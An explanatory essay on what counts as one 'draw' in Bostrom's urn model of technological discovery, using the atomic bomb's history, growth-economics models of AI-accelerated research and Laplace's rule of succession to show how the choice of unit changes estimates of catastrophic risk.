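# What counts as one draw in the urn model of technological discovery

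## The urn model and what its balls stand for

The urn model compares inventing a technology to pulling a ball out of an urn without knowing its color beforehand. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) used the model to raise the possibility that the urn contains a black ball, "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. Humanity has pulled out a great many white balls, some gray ones and so far no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually pull it out.

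The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's stricter version, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that makes its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, which is roughly the present world order, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks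 it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The words "by default" in the definition of a black ball mean that a ball's color depends partly on the world in which it is drawn. The same invention might be black under today's policing and gray under much tighter policing. Similarly, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it, not on physics alone.

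### Ideas, inventions, capabilities

Bostrom never settles on what one ball stands for. When he introduces the urn, the balls represent "possible ideas, discoveries, technological inventions", which are three different things. Later he writes that "with each act of invention, we reach into the urn anew", which would make each act one draw. The strict form of the hypothesis is about capabilities, meaning what people are able to do, however many inventions that took. He also uses "technology" so broadly that institutional designs, ideologies and memes could be black balls.

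One of Bostrom's illustrations falls between these readings. A biology lab publishes an article in *Science*, and a blogger then posts a way for anybody to use the result for mass destruction. The draw took place when the article came out if we count papers, but when the post went up, or when the first reader managed to follow it, if we count capabilities. Bostrom also allows that several years may pass before an average person can master a black-ball technology. In that case, the ball leaves the urn well before most people have the capability that makes it dangerous.

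None of this much weakens the hypothesis itself, which is only that a black ball exists. But a claim about rate, such as that society now draws faster than it used to or that AI will make it draw faster still, needs a unit that counts as one draw. The four obvious candidates are the paper, the invention, the capability and the design space. A capability is something that some actor can now do at a given cost and level of skill and could not do before. A design space is a set of possible designs that becomes searchable once some principle, tool or component exists. A draw is then one discovery, counted in whichever of these units is under discussion.

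### Bostrom's repairs to the urn

Bostrom acknowledges that the urn model is crude and refines it in one paragraph to accommodate differential technological development, the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This policy makes sense only if people can partly predict a ball's color, so he gives the balls textures that correlate with color and that a researcher can feel before drawing. Laser isotope separation, which might make weapons-grade uranium cheaper to produce, would have a worrying texture, and he advises researchers not to pursue it. Textures don't change the number of draws, but they mean that some draws are riskier than others. A thousand draws by cautious people carry less risk than a thousand by people looking for weapons.

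He then ties some of the balls together with strings or elastic bands, so that pulling on one drags others along. A draw could then mean one pull or one ball. If an average pull brings out five balls, there are five times as many balls as pulls, and if each ball has the same small chance of being black, a pull has about five times that chance of including a black ball. Anyone who quotes a risk "per draw" therefore has to say which they mean.

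The urn must also be "highly tubular", because certain technologies have to emerge before others come within reach. Bostrom does not expect to find a society with both jet planes and flint axes. A hand in a tube can only reach the balls near the opening, so the balls drawn so far come only from the top, and the mix further down could be quite different.

Finally, Bostrom replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors who all reach in at once. Two people can make the same discovery within days of each other, which cannot happen in a literal urn because nobody can draw a ball that is already out. Either the second discovery is not a draw, or a draw is an act of discovering rather than a ball. Researchers sometimes excuse dangerous work on the ground that somebody else would do it anyway, and Bostrom answers in a note that a researcher's effort at least changes the date of the discovery.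 If that is the main effect of adding researchers, then a larger crowd draws the same balls sooner, and it is not obvious that it draws any more of them.

### The atomic bomb as a counting problem

Bostrom's longest example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the thought experiment, a bomb takes only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s. Szilard wants to keep it secret, but he will not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the knowledge. Even if he gets the US government to ban nuclear physics outright, some of the physicists who have lost their field guess the reason, and scientists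 abroad find the effect independently. In the optimistic version, after the first cities are destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and put everyone under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down, and the fighting ends only when nobody is able to build a bomb any more.

That world differs from the real one almost entirely in how easy the bomb material is to make. Nielsen estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion, bought as electricity at around five cents per kilowatt hour, would cost about $50,000. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the bomb, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The weapons designer Ted Taylor, whom Nielsen also cites, said that a crude bomb needs about a dozen kilos of plutonium oxide powder, some high explosives and a few things from a hardware store, but nobody knows an easy way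 to make the powder.

Bostrom's verdict on the real history is that "we pulled out a gray ball that time". It is surprisingly hard to say when.

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of usable atomic energy as "moonshine". Irritated, Szilard thought of a way to get it, which was to find an element that gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one and so could sustain a chain reaction. He recalls in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* that he did not see how to find such an element. He applied for a British patent in 1934 anyway, and later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, calls the patent speculative and says it was not a patent on a bomb, because Szilard did not know whether a chain reaction was possible or what material might sustain one. *Nuclear Fission*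 (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) recounts that Szilard wrongly hoped beryllium would work, that indium then failed too, and that in the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later, after learning of fission, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

Physicists had been producing fission for years without recognizing it. Laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris fired neutrons at uranium and attributed much of the resulting radioactivity to new elements heavier than uranium. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that a product they had taken for radium was barium, which sits in the middle of the periodic table. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. According to Badash and colleagues, Frisch confirmed this by experiment on January 13, 1939, a team at Columbia University did so on January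 25 without knowing of his result, and groups in Washington and Baltimore followed on January 28. In March and April, experiments in Paris and New York showed that each fission releases two or more neutrons on average, which was the property Szilard had been looking for.

The Manhattan Project then produced material for the bomb by two routes. Slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and the project built plants in Tennessee to separate it. It also built reactors that turned the common isotope, uranium-238, into plutonium. The bomb tested in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, used plutonium. The uranium bomb was dropped on Hiroshima without a full test because, according to the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test*, there was enough weapons-grade uranium for only one bomb and its designers trusted the simple gun-type mechanism.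 Officials had at first planned no test of any kind, according to the Department of Energy's *Testing the Bomb*. They changed their minds because plutonium turned out to need implosion, a much harder method.

If each paper counts as a draw, it is unclear which one drew the gray ball of nuclear fission. The survey article *Nuclear Fission* (1940) treats fission as one discovery, first published on January 6, 1939. But that first paper reported a puzzling chemical result, and Hahn and Strassmann allowed that a run of coincidences might have misled them. Other papers explained the result and reported the neutrons. The physicist Louis Turner's January 1940 review of the subject cited 133 references, according to The Science Bookstore's *Turners bibliographic review of nuclear fission 1934 1940* (2013). Secrecy ended open publication soon afterwards, so a count of published papers would show little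 for the years when the bomb was developed.

Inventions have the opposite problem, because there are far too many. Between 1942 and January 1947, the Manhattan Project's patent office docketed over 5,600 inventions relating to the bomb and filed some 2,100 secret patent applications, according to Wellerstein. More than 150 patents covered a single machine, the calutron, which separated uranium isotopes with a large magnet. The antennas that measured the falling bomb's height came from outside the project, and their inventors had designed them to warn pilots of aircraft approaching from behind. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb has no single inventor. It is equally hard to pick out one of the 5,600 inventions as the gray ball. A barometric switch, for example, is harmless alone. The strings in Bostrom's repaired urn represent this situation, but the bomb's string would have thousands of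 balls on it.

If the balls stand for capabilities, this one was drawn in the summer of 1945, when the United States became able to destroy a city with one bomb. The July test in New Mexico is the natural date, though perhaps not the right one, because it proved a different weapon from the gun-type uranium bomb. If the gun design was as reliable as its builders thought, the capability existed as soon as they had enough uranium-235 to load it. The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years later, and by Bostrom's count nine states have them now. That could count as one draw for the world or as a separate draw for each of the nine states.

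If a draw is the opening of a design space, this draw came in the spring of 1939. Physicists then knew that uranium splits and gives off spare neutrons, so they could start searching a family of devices that included reactors, gun-type bombs and implosion bombs. Nobody could yet tell the ball's color because, for all anyone knew, the new space contained something as simple as the glass-and-battery bomb. It took years of further work to learn how demanding the real designs were.

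Bostrom's remark about the gray ball fits best if balls stand for capabilities. He makes it just after noting that fissile material is difficult to produce, and the thought experiment turns the ball from gray to black by making the recipe easier. A different danger would put the draw at a different date. In 1942 Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the 1945 test confirmed this. Had they been wrong, the first explosion would have been the fatal event, regardless of how difficult it was to make a second bomb.

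### Hazard per draw, hazard per year and the AI multiplier

Calculating risk with the urn model takes three quantities. The hazard per draw is the chance that one draw is a black ball, given that no earlier draw was. The hazard per year is the chance of drawing a black ball in a year. If a society makes *n* draws a year and each carries the same hazard *h*, the hazard per year is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*, which is very close to *n* × *h* when the chances are small. The AI multiplier is the number of draws per year with AI divided by the number without it, with draws counted in a stated unit.

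If balls are not put back, the hazard per draw rises slightly as harmless balls are removed. When an urn that started with *N* balls, *b* of them black, has lost *k* harmless ones, a blind draw has a *b* / (*N* − *k*) chance of being black. For one black ball in a million, the hazard rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 900,000 after 100,000 harmless draws. This hardly matters in an urn as large as the one Bostrom imagines, and the balls' textures or the urn's tubular shape could easily have a much larger effect.

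The choice of unit can matter much more, as some invented figures show. Suppose a field produces 10,000 papers and 100 inventions a year, and its hazard per year is 1 in 1,000. The hazard is then 1 in 10 million per paper, or 1 in 100,000 per invention, and either figure gives the same result as long as papers and inventions keep the same proportion. Now suppose AI raises the output to 50,000 papers and 200 inventions, so that the AI multiplier is 5 in papers and 2 in inventions. Holding the hazard per paper fixed gives a hazard per year of 5 in 1,000, or about 4.9 percent over a decade, while holding the hazard per invention fixed gives 2 in 1,000, or about 2 percent over a decade. Both hazards cannot have stayed fixed, because papers multiplied faster than inventions. If the hazard per invention stayed the same, the hazard per paper must have dropped from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 25 million.

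## The argument that AI adds risk by adding draws

The urn model suggests a simple reason to think that AI makes civilization less safe. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Discoveries come as draws that one could count.
2. Every draw has some small chance of being a black ball.
3. AI multiplies the number of draws per year.
4. AI leaves the chance that any one draw is black unchanged.
5. So AI multiplies the hazard per year by about the same factor.

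Multiplying the yearly risk by the increase in draws is approximately right as long as the risk is small. At higher risks it gives too large a figure, because a civilization can end only once. Ten times as many draws raise a yearly risk of 10 percent to about 65 percent, not 100.

This argument is a reconstruction from several writers' work. *A toy model for technological existential risk* treats existential risk over the next century as the chance that humanity draws a black ball in that time, assuming that most of the risk comes from new technologies. The fixed chance per draw comes from the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of 2016. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), a paper on whether faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. In their description, every proportional improvement in technology carries the same hazard,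 however quickly it happens.

The AI part of the argument comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that this would "significantly increase the per-year risk of global catastrophe for many years". That is close to the conclusion above, but their reasons go beyond the urn model. They expect new bioweapons and drone swarms, much larger nuclear arsenals, and wars that start because a state fears losing its lead. They add that technology can also protect against catastrophe, and say they are not arguing that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They don't assume a fixed risk per discovery, so anyone who wants to derive a yearly hazard from their forecast has to add that assumption.

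### When the unit matters

Counting smaller things as draws gives more draws, but the estimated total risk stays the same as long as the hazard per draw shrinks to match.

Changing the unit that counts as a draw does not by itself change the yearly hazard. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being a black ball. The hazard per year is about 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.001. If every 100 papers make up one invention, the same year contains 10 inventions. An invention is black if any of its papers is, which has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100, or about 1 in 10,000, so the hazard per year is again about 0.001. The two methods agree exactly, because if *h* is the hazard per paper, the chance of getting through the year safely is (1 − *h*)^1000 counted in papers and ((1 − *h*)^100)^10 counted in inventions, which are equal. More generally, if a year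 has a small hazard *H* and contains *n* draws in some unit, the average hazard per draw is about *H*/*n*, and multiplying by *n* gives back *H* whatever the unit.

Counting papers as draws and counting inventions as draws give different risks when AI changes the ratio of papers to inventions. If AI triples this field's papers but raises its inventions by only half, the hazard per year is 0.003 if the hazard per paper is fixed, and 0.0015 if the hazard per invention is fixed. Over a century, the chance of drawing a black ball is about 26 percent if each paper is a draw and 14 percent if each invention is, compared with 9.5 percent without AI.

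At most one of these figures can be right, and both may be wrong. If the true hazard were 0.002, the hazard would have fallen by a third per paper and risen by a third per invention.

In any unit, the hazard per year changes by a factor equal to the AI multiplier times the factor by which the hazard per draw changes. This product must be the same in every unit, so if the AI multiplier differs between two units, the hazard per draw can stay fixed in at most one of them.

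The fourth step of the argument is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what counts as one draw, and that choice involves a factual claim about where the danger comes from. For instance, holding the hazard per paper fixed assumes that the additional papers are as likely to contain something lethal as the old ones were, even though most of them lead to no additional invention. That might be true, but it needs a separate argument, which the urn model doesn't provide.

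### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's effect in years of progress at the usual pace, not in papers or inventions. They ask how much research effort it would take to fit a hundred such years into ten.

They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. Human effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimated in 2025 that AI effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year models of a given ability became about ten times cheaper to run and companies had about 2.5 times as much hardware to run them on. If AI effort caught up with human effort while growing at anything like that pace, total research effort would soon be growing about as fast as AI effort.

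Twice the effort does not bring twice the progress, however. To convert one into the other, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, a standard tool of growth economics:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which they measure as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Ȧ/A is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ represents "stepping on toes", which happens when people working at the same time duplicate each other's research. They set λ at 3/4, so a hundredfold increase in effort makes research only about 32 times faster. The exponent β represents "fishing out", which means that researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. They set β at 2.4, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective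 number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

Under this function, when effort grows at a steady rate, technology grows at λ/β times that rate. Effort growth of 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of 1.25 percent a year, which raises the level of technology about 3.5 times over a century. Achieving the same progress in a decade requires technology to grow 12.5 percent a year. Reaching that rate immediately requires effort to jump by a factor of 10^(4/3), or about 21.5, because of stepping on toes. Sustaining it for ten years requires effort to grow 40 percent a year after that, or about 29-fold, because of fishing out. In total, effort rises about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, effort has to roughly double every year, which multiplies it about a thousandfold over the decade.

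Their conservative scenario goes well beyond this, even though it assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and that AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, which makes it ten million times larger after a decade. Under the idea production function, this raises the level of technology about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

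Ten million times the effort thus gives about 30 times the speed, averaged over the decade. Counting a year of one researcher's work as a draw would give an enormous AI multiplier, but much of that work would be duplicated or spent on hard searches for ideas that used to come easily. The third step of the argument depends on how much AI multiplies discoveries, which effort measures poorly.

The conversion also depends on the choice of function. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider researchers who first do the tasks that can run in parallel and eventually have to wait for experiments that must run one after another. They model this by making the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, about 13 times as fast, before accounting for any fishing out. They concede that the case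 for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this model. They still think such progress is more likely than not, because AI could design much better experiments and some fields need few experiments.

Economists disagree widely about the size of the speed-up. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote the prediction of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10. They compare this with a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which the slowest tasks hold back the rest, so output is only 4 percent above its usual path after 20 years and 19 percent after 40. Agrawal and colleagues would call a doubling of the economic growth rate transformational. These are forecasts of progress or output, and converting them into a number of draws takes a further step.

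That step is hard because a century of progress includes such different kinds of things. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of what the world gained between 1925 and 2025 includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems, game theory, penicillin, assault rifles, national electricity grids, the atomic bomb, decolonisation, Maoism and existentialism. A theorem may fit in one paper, but game theory is an entire field, a national grid is infrastructure built from older inventions, and decolonisation is a political process. The atomic bomb is a single entry, although the Manhattan Project's patent office recorded thousands of inventions for it. The list conveys how much can change in a hundred years, but nobody could tell whether it contains eighty draws or eighty thousand.

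A compressed century would also contain a different mix of discoveries from an ordinary one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics, and they note that total progress could reach a century's worth even if medicine made none. Their measure could therefore give the same total for a decade that produced mostly new theorems as for one that produced mostly new pathogens.

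Even a single-number measure of technology, such as total factor productivity, doesn't settle what counts as one draw. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who refer to new technologies as "draws from Bostrom's urn", offer two ways to count draws from the level of technology. One draw could be a fixed amount added to the level or a fixed percentage increase in it. In the conservative scenario, technology rises 50-fold in a decade, compared with about 13 percent in an ordinary decade. With the same forecast and data, the AI decade contains about 31 times as many draws as the ordinary one if draws are percentage steps, and about 370 times as many if they are fixed amounts.

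The choice also changes what the model implies about past hazard. If technology has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate and each percentage step carries the same hazard, the hazard per year has been flat. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, anyone who counts in percentage steps and thinks the hazard has risen must believe that each step has become more dangerous. If a draw is instead a fixed amount of technology, the number of draws per year grows with the level of technology, so the hazard per year rises even if no draw is more dangerous than the last.

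### The same draws, sooner

Suppose that AI fits a century of draws into a decade and that the hazard per draw stays fixed. In the field with 1,000 papers a year, a century contains 100,000 papers, and the chance that at least one of them is black is 9.5 percent. That chance is the same whether the papers take a hundred years or ten, because AI makes the hazard per year ten times higher but cuts the number of years to a tenth.

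The most important objection to the argument is that AI may only bring forward draws that would have happened anyway, which could be true even if every premise of the argument is correct. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a sequence of experiments that each carry some risk, and write that "an acceleration that only pulls forward their date leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged". The same possibility arises with Bostrom's crowd of prospectors, since having more people draw from the urn may only bring the same balls out earlier.

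Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with a hazard per year that, at a given level of technology, is proportional to *v*^ζ, where *v* is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard depends on speed. Crossing a given stretch of technology takes a time proportional to 1/*v*, so the risk of crossing it is proportional to *v*^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises that risk by about 41 percent, and if ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers it by about 29 percent. If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on the risk. A fixed hazard per draw is this last case, so the argument's own premises imply that a pure speed-up leaves the total risk unchanged, whichever unit the hazard is fixed in.

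AI does add to the total risk if it leads people to make draws they would otherwise never have made. In Jones's model, it is best to halt technological development at some finite level. The speed of reaching that level makes no difference, but going past it does. The effect of AI also depends on the period considered. If AI keeps the field at ten times its usual pace for a whole century, the field publishes a million papers and the chance of a black ball in that century is about 63 percent. AI therefore makes the risk before 2100 much higher, but it may not change the risk of ever drawing a black ball.

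The urn model also leaves out a kind of risk that faster progress can reduce. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as living with a nuclear arsenal, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, and step or transition risks, such as drawing a ball, which come with a particular event. Faster progress shortens exposure to state risks if it leads to safer conditions. In one example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a 65 percent chance of long-term survival and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. A sudden leap of ten years along the same path raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They also argue that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety, so risk could rise and then fall as technology advances. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological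 growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

The reply is that defences and institutions may not speed up along with the discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if every historical process ran faster by the same factor, the same events would simply happen sooner. But human beings would not run faster. They imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. In that decade, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the squeezed century to one of normal length in which everybody is awake for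 only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a mathematical version of this reply. In their example, the hazard per year is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + *t*)^2, where *t* is calendar time. Safety measures therefore improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk over all time is finite and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, with the same safety factor, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

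The reply is a good one, but it saves the conclusion by giving up the premise that the hazard per draw is fixed. If a pathogen design is more dangerous when it arrives before the vaccine, then the same draw is more likely to be black when discovery is fast than when it is slow. The words "by default" in Bostrom's definition allow for this. How much AI adds to the total risk then depends on how far discoveries get ahead of defences. A society that made ten times as many draws could be safer than one that made twice as many, if only the first society's defences kept up.

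How much policy can compensate is uncertain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers total transition risk if ζ < 1 + *b*/(γ − 1), provided γ is above 1 and society already gives up some consumption for safety. *b* measures how sharply these sacrifices reduce the hazard, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ at 2, the top of the standard range, the limit on ζ is 1 + *b*, so a society with effective safety measures could lower its total risk by speeding up briefly, even when simultaneous experiments are considerably riskier than successive ones. The limit is 1 if society has not yet started making these sacrifices.

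This result assumes that governments choose the best policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy falls far short of that. It also assumes that one safety effort covers every experiment under way. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

### A year of science as the unit

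Another way to avoid the counting problem is to treat a whole year of science as one draw. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) does roughly this to ask whether a philanthropist should pay to make science faster. An extra year's worth of science brings forward everything that follows, including better health and higher incomes, but also the date at which people can engineer much deadlier viruses, while a year's pause delays all of it.

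Clancy assumes that at some point biology reaches a threshold and the annual risk of a biological catastrophe jumps, beginning what the report calls the time of perils. Most years of science contain no such jump and matter for risk because they bring it closer. If the perils never end, speeding up science by one year means living with them for one more year.

This lets us compare harms and benefits without counting papers or inventions. Leaving aside the end of civilization, Clancy finds that the benefits of science outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers raise the annual death rate by less than roughly 0.15 percentage points, or about 12 million additional deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. Clancy argues that the best available forecasts are substantially lower.

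The answer also depends on what ends the time of perils. If science eventually provides the defences, faster science may shorten the dangerous period. Clancy describes a worse case in which the defences come from AI developed mostly outside academic science. Suppose dangerous biology would arrive in 2040 and AI-based defences in 2045. A program that speeds up biology by two years, but not AI, would extend the dangerous period from five years to seven. The risk would rise by about two-fifths, even though biologists would make the same discoveries in the same order.

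The calculation becomes much less certain when it includes the possible end of civilization. Clancy relies on a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks. Half were superforecasters with good records on short-term questions, and half were subject experts. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave 10.25 percent. The gap is much wider for extinction, for which Clancy estimates that the experts' annual figure is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' figure implies that science should not be accelerated if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more to justify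 the same conclusion.

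## What a record without a black ball shows in each unit

Any calculation with the urn model needs a hazard per draw, and nobody knows what it is. The only direct evidence is that people have made a great many draws and none produced a black ball. The classic way to turn such a record into a probability is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. If something has happened in all of *n* trials, the rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next one. In his notorious sunrise example, Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why days and seasons are regular.

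To apply the rule to the urn, let θ be the share of black balls. Suppose that before the first draw every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

1. For a given θ, the chance that *n* draws in a row are harmless is (1 − θ)^*n*.
2. Averaging this over all values of θ gives 1/(*n* + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance that *n* + *m* draws in a row are harmless is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
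4. Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* draws are harmless, given that the first *n* were. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
5. The chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After *n* draws without a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one is 1/(*n* + 2) for a single further draw and exactly one half for *n* + 1 further draws. The rule assumes exchangeability, the judgement that a sequence of outcomes would be just as probable in any other order. Zabell shows that it also holds when balls are drawn from a finite urn and not put back, provided that every possible number of black balls was equally likely at the start.

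### Harling's four figures

Robert Harling's *A toy model for technological existential risk* (2020) uses this formula to estimate the chance that humanity draws a black ball in the next hundred years. It counts draws in four ways. The first treats each year since the agricultural revolution as a draw. The second also counts years but starts around 1750, because Harling assumes that people discovered the vast majority of technology after that. The third counts person-years, each being one year of one person's life, and the fourth counts every $1 billion of world output, which Harling assumes will grow by 2 percent a year.

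| One draw | Past draws (*n*) | Draws in the next century (*m*) | *m*/*n* | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year, since agriculture | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| A year, since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 | 28% |
| A person-year, since 1750 | 6.2 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 1.6 | 62% |
| $1 billion of output, since 1750 | 3.94 × 10^6 | 3.76 × 10^7 | 9.5 | 90% |

Harling advises against taking the model too literally, and concludes only that the lack of harm so far is a poor reason to be confident about a future with much more technology. Harling also tried a few unit sizes, and the choice didn't seem to matter, but Harling had no proof.

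Splitting every draw into *k* smaller ones multiplies both *n* and *m* by *k*, so the chance becomes *km*/(*kn* + *km* + 1), which equals *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*k*). Only the last term changes, and it was already tiny. For a record starting in 1750, the chance is 28.49 percent with yearly draws and 28.56 percent with monthly draws, and no finer unit can raise it above 28.58 percent.

The size of the unit matters when there are very few draws. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts each year as a trial and gets 10 in 21, or about 48 percent, for the same period. The chance approaches one half as the units get smaller.

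The kind of unit matters much more, because it fixes the ratio of future draws to past ones. When *n* is large, the formula is very nearly *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is that ratio, *m*/*n*. The next century is 40 percent as long as the period since 1750, but on Harling's assumptions its economic output will be nine and a half times as large. The same uneventful history therefore gives 28 percent if draws are counted in years and 90 percent if they are counted in output. Using the first figure requires believing that the hazard per year has been constant since 1750, and using the second that it has risen in step with the world economy.

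The gap between Harling's first two figures comes from the start date, since both count years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on how forecasters misuse the rule, recommends starting the count when the event became significantly more likely, and averaging over several dates if no single one stands out. Its example is the collapse of the Gherkin, a London office building finished in 2003, for which earlier years shouldn't count. By that standard, 10,000 years looks far too long for a technology that destroys civilization. Someone who thought the danger began with the atomic bomb in 1945 would have had 75 years without such destruction by 2020, which gives a 57 percent chance of it in the next century.

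Suppose the unit is one that grows steadily, so that the number of draws per year has always doubled every 35 years. The total number of draws ever made then also doubles every 35 years, so the next 35 years will contain as many draws as the whole of the past, and the rule gives an even chance of a black ball in that period. But it would have given the same chance in each earlier 35-year period. The probability of drawing no black ball in seven such periods, or 245 years, would have been about 1 in 128, so either humanity has been very lucky or the uniform prior was too pessimistic.

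### Ten times as many draws

Suppose AI makes the next century contain ten times as many draws as it otherwise would. If we count in years since 1750, *n* stays at 250 and *m* rises from 100 to 1,000 years' worth of draws, so the chance of a black ball rises from 28 percent to 80 percent.

The rise would be larger if the hazard per draw were known. A known, constant hazard that gave 28 percent over an ordinary century would give more than 96 percent with ten times the draws. The rule gives a lower figure because θ is unknown. Some urns are much safer than others, and a civilization that gets through the first few hundred additional draws is probably drawing from one of the safer ones.

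Over a single year the chance rises almost tenfold, from 0.4 percent to 3.8 percent, which agrees with the claim that AI multiplies the yearly hazard by about the AI multiplier. Over a century, the effect of the same multiplier depends heavily on the unit. It raises the chance from 1 percent to 9 percent if draws are years since the agricultural revolution, but only from 90 percent to 99 percent if they are billions of dollars of output. If draws are person-years, there may be no multiplier, since AI does research without adding people.

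### An urn that may have no black ball

Anyone who uses the rule with a uniform prior has practically assumed the vulnerable world hypothesis before looking at the record. If an urn holds a million balls and every number of black ones from zero to a million is equally likely, the chance that there are none is 1 in 1,000,001. After 250 harmless draws, it rises to 251 in 1,000,001, or about 0.025 percent. In an infinite urn, the chance is zero. Zabell calls this kind of assumption "hidden baggage".

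Augustus De Morgan, who helped popularize Laplace's work, noticed in 1847 that if 100 instances have all turned out the same way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest matching them. He granted that this conflicted with "all our notions" and explained that people usually know more than the bare count. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) illustrates the problem with the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18 and found no exception. Laplace's rule would still give an even chance of an exception in the next stretch of the same length, but hardly any mathematician would bet on one at those odds.

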